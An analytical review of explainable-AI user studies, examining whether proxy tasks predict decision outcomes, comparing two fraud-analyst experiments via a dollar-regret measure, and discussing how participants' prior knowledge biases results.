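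The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the explanations, as the proxy task had done. If so, asking people to talk while they work, a standard way to study how they use a system, changes how they use it. If these 11 people had shared the preferences of the online participants in the decision task, there would have been only about a 2% chance that at least eight of them would prefer examples. The difference is therefore probably real, but talking may not be the cause. The participants were also younger and more educated than a typical online sample, a researcher was present, and no comparison group did the task in silence.

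Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that talking was the cause. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a 2019 review, describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which simply voicing one's thoughts did not change performance. Performance improved when researchers also asked people for other information, such as the reasons for their thoughts. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to voice their thought process, which seems closer to simply voicing thoughts than to giving reasons for them. But the meta-analysis was about performance, and talking could still affect which explanations people prefer.

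In the interviews, many participants said that mistakes were easier to spot with examples, yet they agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when they saw examples. This differs from the main result, where people online agreed with the AI's mistakes less often when they saw examples.

### How much attention people give to explanations

The argument about forced attention assumes that people often skip explanations when they make decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this by accident. The team behind the Eurovision experiment had planned to compare several explanation formats and assumed that participants would read them.

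The analysis covered 283 people, who judged from academic and personal records whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and then made a final choice. Seventy-two people saw the suggestion without an explanation. The others also saw which facts had influenced it most, shown as highlighting in the student's record, a bar chart or a text.

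In 44.8% of cases, people made their final choice less than five seconds after the suggestion appeared. This figure seems to include people who had no explanation to read, since the median for everyone was 5.9 seconds. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who received it did not follow it. That 87% overstates how many people ignore explanations. Spillner and colleagues concede that the instruction was too well hidden, and it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Some people may also have read the instruction and decided not to give an answer they knew was wrong.

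People spent only about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save time, since an explanation is less likely to change an answer that the AI has just confirmed. Quick choices were also more often right. People were correct 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20, probably because they spent longer on harder cases.

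Spending longer on explanations did not reliably lead to better judgement. People took about four times as long to make their final choice when they had a text explanation as when they had none, and text explanations greatly increased the odds that they would switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them. But people without experience of AI switched almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). These figures come from small subgroups, but they suggest that reading an explanation can make people easier to persuade without making them more critical.

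Close attention doesn't guarantee understanding either. In the hotel review experiment, explanations did not help people predict the classifier's output, even after they had edited reviews in training. Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because people in earlier studies could not edit the inputs.

The student experiment shows that people often give explanations little time, but it had no proxy task, so it doesn't show that this makes proxy results misleading. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may also have changed how people behaved. In a later apartment-pricing experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people also made their own estimates first. Those who saw the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than similar groups in the team's earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that people noticed the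 unusual apartments before the details of the model could distract them.

### Other tests of whether proxy results carry over

The original 2018 apartment experiment is in one way a better test than the food experiments, because the same people did both tasks on the same items. For each apartment, participants first predicted the model's price, then saw that price and gave their own estimate. They followed the model that was easiest to predict no more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, and again found no significant difference in how closely people followed the two models (p = 0.63). Their analysis accounted for each person giving several answers.

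This result suggests that the gap has causes other than inattention. Participants had to predict the model's price before making their own estimate, so they had already thought about the model when they made the decision. People may understand how a model calculates a price and still not know whether the price is right.

The proxy task did identify the worst version of the model, the one with eight inputs and visible weights. In both experiments, people found this version the hardest to predict and made larger errors in their own estimates with it than with the other three (p = 0.007 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second). The researchers noticed this only after their planned analyses, but chance is a less likely explanation because it happened twice. Forward simulation may therefore be better at detecting presentations that overwhelm people than at finding the one that helps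 them most.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, provides the broadest comparison. Müller separates tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output or detecting its biases, from tasks about the image, such as classifying it with the AI's help. Saliency maps helped less often in tasks about the image. They did not tend to help people classify everyday objects or similar bird species, and usually did not help doctors with medical images.

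In tasks about the AI, the maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong, because they could reveal that it was relying on the wrong part of the image. In tasks about the image, Müller reports benefits only when the AI was right and the maps could direct people to the relevant part. If this is correct, a proxy study could show that maps help people predict an AI's mistakes, even though the same maps would not help them avoid those mistakes when making their own decisions.

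The evidence for the second half of that pattern is weaker than it appears. Two of the five studies that Müller cites for it, including the one by Colin and colleagues, asked participants to predict the AI, so they belong with the tasks about the AI. Müller also compares studies that used different images, models and participants, and counts results without measuring effect sizes. Only about half of the studies reported statistical tests of people's performance.

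Müller also found that results varied widely among tasks about the AI. Colin and colleagues, for instance, used the same prediction task for huskies and foxes, but saliency maps helped only with the huskies. The mental work a task requires may therefore matter more than whether people are predicting or deciding.

Only four of the 68 studies combined a task about the AI with one about the image. Even a study with both tasks shows little about how well one predicts the other if it compares only two types of explanation, because the tasks would agree on the better type half the time by chance. A stronger test would use ten or more types in both tasks, with people randomly assigned to each, and check whether the rankings match.

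### The case for proxy tasks

Researchers defend proxy tasks on three grounds: they are cheap, they allow more control, and understanding an AI can be worthwhile in itself.

The most common argument for proxy tasks is that realistic studies take time and money. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this could slow progress, and they call for cheaper tests that predict real results. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody could test every combination of explanation and task on people. They used simulated users to find promising explanations, then tested those on real people. The simulations best predicted the decisions of the top-performing participants, so this method may work less well for explanations aimed at people who struggle.

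However, asking for predictions instead of decisions saves little money by itself. At the stated rates, paying everyone recruited for the food experiments would have cost $400 for the proxy task (200 people at $2) and $565 for the decision task (113 people at $5). The large savings come from replacing specialists with lay people and real cases with simple ones, and researchers can do both in a decision task too. If the explanation is meant to support decisions, they should usually ask lay participants to make decisions.

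Experimental control is a better reason to use a proxy task. Baer and colleagues used artificial curves, so they could make heat maps less accurate while keeping everything else the same. In a decision task, inaccurate explanations might lower people's scores by making them distrust the AI, even if they understand it as well as before. Forward simulation comes closer to measuring understanding separately from trust, as long as participants can't succeed by guessing the true answer.

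Baer and colleagues accept that success in forward simulation may not lead to better decisions. But they call the ability to predict an AI "a minimal requirement", because an explanation that doesn't give people this ability in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. This is reasonable for data like their curves, where people have no knowledge or intuition to rely on, but less convincing where people can judge the output themselves. Anyone who sees the AI list bacon for a plate of apples can reject its answer, even if they can't predict what it will list for the next plate. Failure in a proxy task is therefore a good reason to abandon an explanation mainly when people can't judge the output themselves.

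The third defence is that some people need to understand the AI for its own sake. An auditor checking a loan model for forbidden inputs, or a developer looking for a bug, is paid to study the model, so a task that forces participants to pay attention to it resembles the real work. Saliency maps help most consistently in this kind of task. Müller found that in several experiments they helped people detect biases, and professional developers said in interviews that they were useful. However, the developers sometimes stopped looking after finding one apparent problem in a few examples, and a short proxy task with a single planted bias would not reveal this.

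Even for these users, researchers have to choose the right proxy task. Nofshin and colleagues found that faithfulness mattered when people had to predict an output or check for forbidden features. When people had to say how a change to the input would affect the output, it mattered more that similar inputs received similar explanations. An explanation that does well in forward simulation may therefore be the wrong one for a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. Liao and colleagues accept proxy tasks as a compromise when resources are limited, but they say it is an open question how to design one that keeps the essential requirements of the real task.

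## Two experiments with professional fraud analysts

A study can resemble real work in five respects: the task, the data, the users, the actions they can take and the measure of success. For example, a study of loan explanations might give real loan officers real applications but not let them ask an applicant for more documents. Researchers rarely find out which respects matter, because studies that differ in one usually differ in most of the others.

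Two experiments on fraud detection at the same online merchant offer a better comparison than most. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three types of explanation on three professional fraud analysts. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) used the same three analysts, made the design closer to their everyday work, and reached a "drastically different conclusion".

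| | 2021 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Review online orders for fraud | The same |
| Data | Real orders, half of them fraudulent | Real orders, 15% of them fraudulent |
| Users | Three professional analysts | The same three |
| Actions | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Measure | Accuracy and decision time | Lost revenue and decision time |

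The task and the users stayed the same, so the comparison can only show what difference the data, the actions and the measure make.

### When half the orders are fraudulent

The merchant's model gives every order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves orders that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review most of the rest, so they work mainly on orders whose scores don't clearly indicate whether they are fraudulent. For each order, they see the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the card's history.

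Jesus and colleagues picked orders from this middle range so that half were fraudulent, compared with the usual 15%. The analysts judged 200 orders from the order data alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 with each of three feature attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

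| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

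The score made the analysts faster but less accurate (p = 0.08, significant at the 10% level that the study used). With explanations, they regained much of the lost accuracy, but no explanation method was significantly better than the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the 2021 paper had found a statistically significant gain from explanations, but the paper does not report one. Pooling the three methods gives a gain of about 7 points with a standard error of about 4, which is suggestive at best.

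### What a wrong decision costs

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. But a merchant loses more from a fraudulent order for $2,000 than from one for $20, and more from approving a fraudulent order than from declining a legitimate one of the same value. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured Percent Dollar Regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

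regret = [(β + δλ) × D − α × F] / [(1 + λ) × L]

D is the total value of the legitimate orders that analysts declined, F the value of the fraudulent orders they approved, and L the value of all legitimate orders. The other symbols are assumptions about the business:

- λ = 3: a customer's future orders are worth three times the current one.
- β = 0.5: a declined order is lost half the time, because some customers pay another way.
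- δ = 0.1: one declined customer in ten never comes back.
- α = −3: an approved fraud costs the merchant three times the value of the order.

If the analyst approves a legitimate order for $100, the merchant can expect $100 now and $300 later, or $400 in total. If the analyst declines it, the merchant can still expect $50 now and $270 later, so the mistake costs $80. Approving a fraudulent order for $100 costs $300.

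The formula above has a minus sign before α, whereas the published one has a plus. With α = −3, the published version would make regret fall whenever an analyst missed a fraud. The reported results also fit only the minus sign. The paper reports a regret of 8.9% when analysts had the model's score. If all orders had the same value, the analysts' error rates in that condition would give a regret of 9.1% with a minus and −4.3% with a plus.

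An analyst can be more accurate than another and still have higher regret. Suppose that 3 of 20 orders are fraudulent and each is for $100. An analyst who approves all 20 is right 85% of the time and loses $900 of a possible $6,800, a regret of 13.2%. An analyst who catches one fraud but declines two legitimate orders is right 80% of the time and loses $760, a regret of 11.2%.

At a fraud rate of 15%, approving every order would have been more accurate than the analysts were in any arm of the 2024 experiment. Accuracy is a poor measure of their work because analysts can raise it by approving suspicious orders. An analyst maximises accuracy by declining only orders that are more likely than not to be fraudulent, but with the merchant's assumed costs, declining pays off once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%.

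### What changed with 15% fraud

In the 2024 experiment, the analysts judged 500 orders in each of seven arms. One new arm used explanations made of random features, and another used irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the order's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4. TreeSHAP is the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Escalated |
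|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
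| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The score cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds (p = 0.0001) and raised accuracy by almost 6 points (p = 0.03), but it did not significantly reduce regret. The analysts declined fewer legitimate orders with the score but caught no more fraud, and fraud accounts for most of the regret.

Real explanations made the analysts slower again, by 16 seconds with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). None of the explanations significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone.

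Part of the difference in time comes from how Amarasinghe and colleagues treated escalated orders. They assumed that each one was decided correctly and added ten minutes for the senior analyst's work. The score reduced escalations by 3.7 percentage points, which takes about 22 seconds off the average time. The analysts' own time fell by only about 6 seconds, from 44 to 38. With explanations, it rose to between 42 and 53 seconds, depending on the type.

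The finding on regret is also weaker than the finding on time. Even if all orders had been worth the same, the difference in regret between two arms would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and unequal values probably make it larger. If an explanation had cut regret from 8.9% to 7%, the researchers could easily have missed it. They report statistical power for decision time but not for regret.

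### What the random and irrelevant explanations revealed

The analysts could tell real explanations from random or irrelevant ones. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and between 27% and 36% of the time with real explanations. With random or irrelevant explanations, they were sure about as often as with the score alone. They also rated the available information much lower than in any other arm, including the one without a score, although they still had the order data and the score.

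These opinions had little effect on the merchant's losses. Regret was 9.0% with random explanations and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% with real ones. Some of the random features may have been relevant by chance, but the analysts did about as well with the irrelevant facts, which were not. The content of the real explanations raised the analysts' confidence, but the experiment gives no evidence that it improved their decisions. A study that collected only the analysts' opinions would probably have recommended the explanations.

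It is less clear whether the irrelevant explanations did harm. The analysts caught 49.3% of the fraud with the score alone and 29.9% with irrelevant explanations. Each arm contained about 75 fraudulent orders, so this difference is about two and a half standard errors. But it is one of several comparisons, and Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the results of these arms as similar. Regret rose by less than a point, partly because the analysts also declined fewer legitimate orders, and perhaps because many of the frauds they missed were small.

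### The order of the arms

In both experiments, the analysts worked through the arms in a fixed order, starting with the data alone, then the score, then the explanations. In the 2024 experiment, TreeSHAP was the first explanation, and the random and irrelevant ones came last. An order effect occurs when people behave differently in a later arm because of what they did earlier, which may have made them more skilled, tired them or led them to stop reading.

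The analysts approved 71.7% of orders in the first arm, 80.8% in the second and more than 85% in the last two. Nobody told them during the experiment how well they were doing, so they may simply have become more lenient over time. That would reduce the fraud caught in later arms, whatever the explanations contained, and could explain much of the apparent harm from irrelevant explanations.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest a different order effect, in which the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw random ones. This could explain why they took 11 seconds less per order with random explanations than with TreeSHAP. Without the penalty for escalations, however, the times are almost the same (49 and 48 seconds). The analysts escalated fewer orders in the random arm, but there is little sign that they read faster.

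The order of the stages does not explain every result. Confidence had risen from stage to stage but dropped in the last two arms, probably because those explanations were poor.

Results from other studies differ on how much order matters. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues. People who saw the AI's correct outputs early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw its errors early underestimated it.

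Pesenti and colleagues found only small effects in two experiments. They asked 713 people in total to correct boxes that supposedly showed where an image classifier had seen a face. Some people saw most of the misplaced boxes early, and others saw them late. The order slightly affected how often people agreed with the boxes within a session, but not across two sessions, and the quality of their corrections stayed high. However, the experiments varied when the errors appeared, not which type of explanation came first, and each image took at most six seconds.

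The fraud study could have reduced the problem, even with three analysts, by having each one switch between types of explanation in short blocks, in a different order from the other two. The analysts would still have remembered what they learned from earlier explanations, but improvement or fatigue would have affected all the arms about equally.

### Three analysts and assumed costs

Three analysts made all 3,500 decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned orders to the arms at random, so the comparison is reasonably fair for these three people, apart from the sequence of the arms. It can't show how other analysts would respond. According to interviews in the longer 2022 version of the paper, one analyst became faster by no longer using explanations that made no sense, while another read the explanations carefully and double-checked them. With only three analysts, each of these habits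 affects a third of the data.

Some analysts also checked the facts in the explanations more thoroughly than they might have at work, which could account for part of the extra time. One found the experiment much less stressful than real reviews. At work, analysts get regular feedback on their mistakes, which might teach them over time when an explanation is useful.

The researchers chose the values in the regret formula after the experiment, using past orders and the analysts' advice. For example, customers returned 2.3 times in a year on average, so they estimated that a customer's future orders are worth three times the current one. The data did not show how often a declined customer pays another way, so they assumed it was half the time. They then tried many other combinations of values, and none produced a significant difference in regret. The result therefore doesn't depend on a convenient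 choice of values, but the measure is so imprecise that most choices would probably show no significant difference.

### Which change made the difference?

Neither study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone, so their results on explanations differ less than the phrase "drastically different" suggests. The clearest difference is in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the 2021 study and raised it by almost 6 in the 2024 study.

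The published error rates allow a rough test of whether the share of fraud or the choice of measure caused this. The table applies three measures to both experiments, assuming all orders were worth the same. The effect of the score is the change from when analysts saw only the order data, and the effect of explanations is the average change from when they saw the score without explanations. All figures are in percentage points.

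| Measure | Score, 2021 | Score, 2024 | Explanations, 2021 | Explanations, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if half the orders are fraudulent | −7.4 | +3.7 | +5.4 | −4.2 |
| Accuracy if 15% are fraudulent | −4.9 | +5.8 | +7.2 | 0.0 |
| Regret (lower is better) | +2.2 | −1.4 | −2.0 | +1.0 |

On all three measures, the score looks harmful in 2021 and helpful in 2024. Explanations look helpful in 2021 and useless or harmful in 2024. If Jesus and colleagues had used regret, or had weighted their results for a realistic share of fraud, they would have ranked the arms much the same way. The studies' results therefore can't differ because of the new measure, so the analysts must have made different decisions.

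Several changes could have caused that. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who are used to little fraud do worse when half the orders are fraudulent. This is plausible, since the analysts declined only about a quarter of the orders in 2021. But they did so in every arm, so this doesn't explain why the score hurt them. In 2024 the analysts could also escalate orders, had more practice, and saw different orders. These changes happened together, so nobody can separate their effects. The reversals could also be due to chance. On the first measure in the table, each is only about two standard errors, even without allowing for three people having made all the decisions.

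In the 2024 experiment, the score had a clear benefit on accuracy but no clear benefit on regret. Both results come from the same decisions, so the difference is due entirely to the new measure. Only with the new control arms was it possible to see that the analysts did about as well with useless explanations as with real ones. Separating the effects of the remaining changes would take an experiment that varies them independently, e.g., by offering the option to escalate on a random half of the days and changing the share of fraud on a separately chosen random half.

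### Newer studies with professionals

Such experiments are hard to arrange. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), two members of the 2024 team, recall that the analysts had to take time away from their regular work to participate. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have also recruited professionals, but most lack a control or differ from real work in at least one way.

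*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, could detect early signs of a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They were right 61% of the time alone, 76% with the AI's prediction, and 79% with the prediction and boxes marking suspicious regions.

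The boxes cut the time per image from 15.9 to 11.7 seconds (p < 0.0001), whereas explanations slowed the fraud analysts down. A box can shorten the search for a tiny lesion, but a list of six features gives an analyst more to read. Practice may also have made the doctors faster, since the paper doesn't report varying the order of the three tasks, but they did not get faster between the first task and the second.

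The data were less realistic than the users, because two thirds of the images showed the disease, compared with about a quarter in the collection they came from. A doctor who called every image diseased would have scored 67%, more than the doctors scored on their own.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 with the AI's estimate, and 14.3 with both the estimate and an explanation. The last improvement was not significant (p = 0.6), and the effect of explanations varied widely between participants. Three improved by six or seven days, while two got worse by more than four. A study with only three participants could have found that explanations help or that they hurt, depending on who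 took part.

The participants were professional sonographers, but the task was unfamiliar because they normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye. The order of the stages was also fixed. Confidence rose at each stage, but Nicolson and colleagues point out that some participants may have felt surer simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* describes a study in which 20 physicians predicted how real lung cancer cases would develop, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy on one question rose from 57% to 65%. No group saw the predictions without the explanations, so the study has the same gap as the earlier one with anaesthesiologists.

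The studies closest to everyday work often have no comparison group. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency as they used an AI tool to search real case files for crimes by the same offender. Eye-tracking showed that the analysts looked at the features behind the AI's predictions, and they often checked the predictions against other evidence. But every analyst saw the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped them find more linked crimes.

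*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system in use to find bank accounts that criminals use to move money. Analysts using the system found its SHAP charts slow to interpret, much as TreeSHAP slowed the fraud analysts down. When a language model turned the charts into short written summaries, the system's users said they could decide sooner whether an alert deserved investigation. A bank could test this by randomly showing some alerts with a summary and others with only the score, then comparing how long analysts take and how many criminal accounts they find.

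## What participants already know

The fraud analysts judged orders for a living, but most participants in studies of explanations have never done the task before. Their prior knowledge limits what they can learn from an explanation, and it can also let them pass a test without reading the explanation. Knowledge of the subject, of AI and of the particular system can each distort a result.

| Knowledge of | What someone in a loan study might know | How it can distort the result |
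|---|---|---|
| The subject | Which applicants tend to repay | They predict the model by working out the right answer, or reject a faithful explanation because it surprises them |
| AI | Models often rely on stand-ins for inputs they never receive, such as a postcode in place of income | They guess the model's habits unaided, or read charts that would puzzle the eventual users |
| The particular system | This model refuses almost anyone with an unpaid bill | The explanation repeats what they know and looks useless |

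*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) adds data analysis skill to the kinds of prior knowledge, since someone can be good at reading charts and know little about loans or AI. Random assignment doesn't help if everyone already knows the information in the explanation, because no group will show a benefit.

### Predicting the model from the right answers

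Hase and Bansal designed their forward simulation test so that people could not do well simply by giving the true answers. Otherwise, someone who knows which loan applicants will repay could ignore the explanation and still correctly predict 90% of the outputs of a model that is right 90% of the time.

More generally, a participant who always gives what they believe to be the true answer scores

score = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

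Here a is the model's accuracy on the test cases, r is how often the participant knows the true answer when the model is right, and w is how often they know it when the model is wrong. The last term is needed because the model has only two possible outputs, so if the participant and the model are both wrong about an applicant, they have given the same answer.

A no-explanation arm guards against mistaking the 90% score for understanding, because people in that arm can use the same shortcut. But an explanation can still raise that score by at most 10 points. An explanation that let our participant predict half of the model's mistakes would raise their score from 90% to only 95%.

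Researchers can remove most of this advantage by testing people on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal did. Someone who always knows the truth then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50%, no better than guessing. The same explanation would raise their score to 75%. The table shows the scores of four people who ignore the explanation.

| Participant | r | w | Score if the model is right on 90% of cases | Score if it is right on 50% |
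|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always knows the truth | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Usually knows it | 80% | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| Finds the model's mistakes harder | 90% | 60% | 85% | 65% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The third participant still beats chance in the balanced test. This is realistic, because a blurred photograph or an unusual applicant can lead both people and models to make errors. Balancing therefore doesn't replace the no-explanation arm.

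Balancing the test also works less well when the model has more than two possible outputs. With four, a participant who knows every right answer and always predicts that the model will give it still scores 50% on a balanced test, while guessing scores 25%. To bring that participant down to chance, the researchers would have to choose cases so that the model was right on only a quarter of them.

### What a balanced test does to realism

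No bank would use a loan model that is wrong about half of all applicants, and participants who notice this error rate may stop taking the model seriously. Showing equal numbers of correct and incorrect model decisions also gives the mistakes much more weight than they would have in ordinary use, which can change whether an explanation appears to help. Suppose an explanation raises participants' rate of correct predictions from 10% to 40% where the model is wrong and lowers it from 95% to 90% where the model is right. On balanced cases, the average score rises by 12.5 points. At the model's usual accuracy of 90%, it falls by 1.5 points.

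The balanced test is still better for finding out whether people have learned where the model goes wrong. To estimate how well people would predict the model's behavior in everyday use, researchers can weight the two sets of results by the model's usual accuracy.

Some researchers use a milder imbalance. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) gave each participant ten cases that an AI had judged correctly and six that it had judged incorrectly. Participants therefore saw an AI that was right 62.5% of the time, although the study's two models were right 80.8% and 75.4% of the time on ordinary test data. The researchers chose not to train worse models, arguing that their errors and explanations would be unrealistic for a system that anyone would accept. Selecting cases from the existing models distorts only how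 often mistakes occur.

### Judging an explanation by one's own reasons

Participants' knowledge of the subject causes a second bias when they judge an explanation by whether they would have given the same reason. The explanation is supposed to describe the model's reasons, which may differ from the participants' own and may even be better.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) discusses an example from a set of genuine and fake hotel reviews, in which the word "Chicago" was an important sign of a fake. The fakes came from paid writers who had to invent a stay in a Chicago hotel, and people who make up a visit are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most readers would probably call the word a silly reason for suspecting a review, and if they dismissed the explanation, they would be rejecting one that was both faithful and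 informative.

The same researchers measured this bias in an experiment. Participants judged whether invented people earned more than $50,000 a year, knowing only their age and education. A simulated AI gave a prediction and highlighted one of the two facts as its reason. Before they started, 70 of the participants had said that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more, which is what the researchers expected most people to believe.

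For half of the profiles, the AI's prediction fitted these beliefs. The 70 people agreed with 90.7% of those predictions when the highlighted reason fitted too, and with 83.6% when it did not, for example when the AI highlighted someone's youth as its reason for predicting a high income (p = 0.017). The predictions were the same in both cases, so the reasons must have made the difference. The effect is modest, a difference of ten answers out of 140. Whether the prediction itself fitted people's beliefs mattered much more, because they agreed with only about a quarter of the predictions that did not.

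When researchers ask a question such as "How good is this explanation?", participants may compare the explanation with their own reasons. Asking which inputs the model relies on makes this less likely, but then the researchers need to know the correct answer.

### Two animals made of blocks

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used invented animals that nobody could know about in advance. Its image generator, Two4Two, draws two abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. A Peeky has one pair of legs shifted inwards, and a Stretchy has the same pair shifted outwards. The generator can also vary the animal's colour, block shape and posture, and the background.

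The researchers planted two biases in the images they used to train a classifier. When the legs were in an ambiguous position, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so colour helped to tell them apart. Stretchies with clearly extended legs tended to have rounder blocks, but their legs already identified them. The researchers then changed one attribute at a time to see what the classifier had learned. Its prediction changed in 41.7% of cases when they moved the legs, in 7.1% when they changed the colour and in 3.9% when they changed the block shape.

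In the main study, 240 people judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. They were split evenly between three arms, which all saw the same number of images. The first arm saw 50 images sorted into five columns by the classifier's output, from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other. Sixt and colleagues call this a baseline explanation, but it shows only inputs and outputs, so it is a no-explanation arm with well-organised images. The second arm saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed until the classifier's answer changed too. The third saw "concepts", groups of images with highlighted regions that the network had processed in a similar way.

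The table shows the percentage of correct answers, after the researchers excluded 48 people whose written comments suggested they had misunderstood the task or copied their answers.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
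| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Concepts did far worse than the sorted images, and worse than guessing. Counterfactuals did slightly better than the sorted images overall, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.44). That overall result combines two opposite effects. Counterfactuals helped people discover that the legs and colour mattered, but they misled some people about the background, because it changed very slightly along with everything else.

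The exclusions may have made the two methods look better than they are. The researchers removed 21 people from the concepts arm and 18 from the counterfactuals arm, but only nine from the arm with sorted images. If the explanations caused some of the misunderstandings, the people they confused most are missing from the results.

Participants have some prior knowledge even of an invented subject, because they have to learn what a Peeky is. Someone who knew only that the legs distinguish the two animals, and assumed the classifier used nothing else, would get three of the five attributes right. Deciding which answers were correct also took some judgement. Changing the block shape changed the classifier's answer only slightly more often than bending the animal did (3.9% against 3.6%), but of the two, the researchers counted only shape as relevant because its effect was consistently in one direction.

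### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar subject | Few people know the right answers | People can't use common sense to catch the AI's mistakes |
| Synthetic data with planted biases | Researchers also know what the model relies on | Tutorials, careful screening and less realistic material |
| Measuring knowledge beforehand | Researchers can check whether the effect depends on it | Extra time, and the questions may influence later answers |
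| Assigning people within levels of expertise | Each arm gets the same mix | Researchers have to classify people before assigning them |

The easiest way to limit the effect of participants' prior knowledge is to choose a subject they don't know well. The leaves in the experiment by Colin and colleagues are one example. The best age to claim a Social Security pension is another, though it is somewhat less unfamiliar.

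Synthetic data costs more. Sixt and colleagues made three professionally narrated tutorial videos, ran more than ten pilot studies and spent about £5,000 in total. But they published the images, videos and study design, and they estimate that testing another method against the sorted images would cost about £1,400. They argue that a method that fails on Two4Two would probably also fail on photographs where the relevant features overlap, as colour and shape do in Two4Two. That is plausible for lay users, but a specialist might use knowledge of anatomy to interpret a highlighted region in a medical scan, and no one has equivalent knowledge of the dataset's invented animals.

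Measuring participants' knowledge does not change the task, and it can correct the researchers' assumptions. In the income experiment, only 70 of the 136 people who answered questions about their beliefs held the beliefs the researchers had expected. Where researchers can write a short test, it is better than self-assessment, because people who know little about a subject may not realise how little they know.

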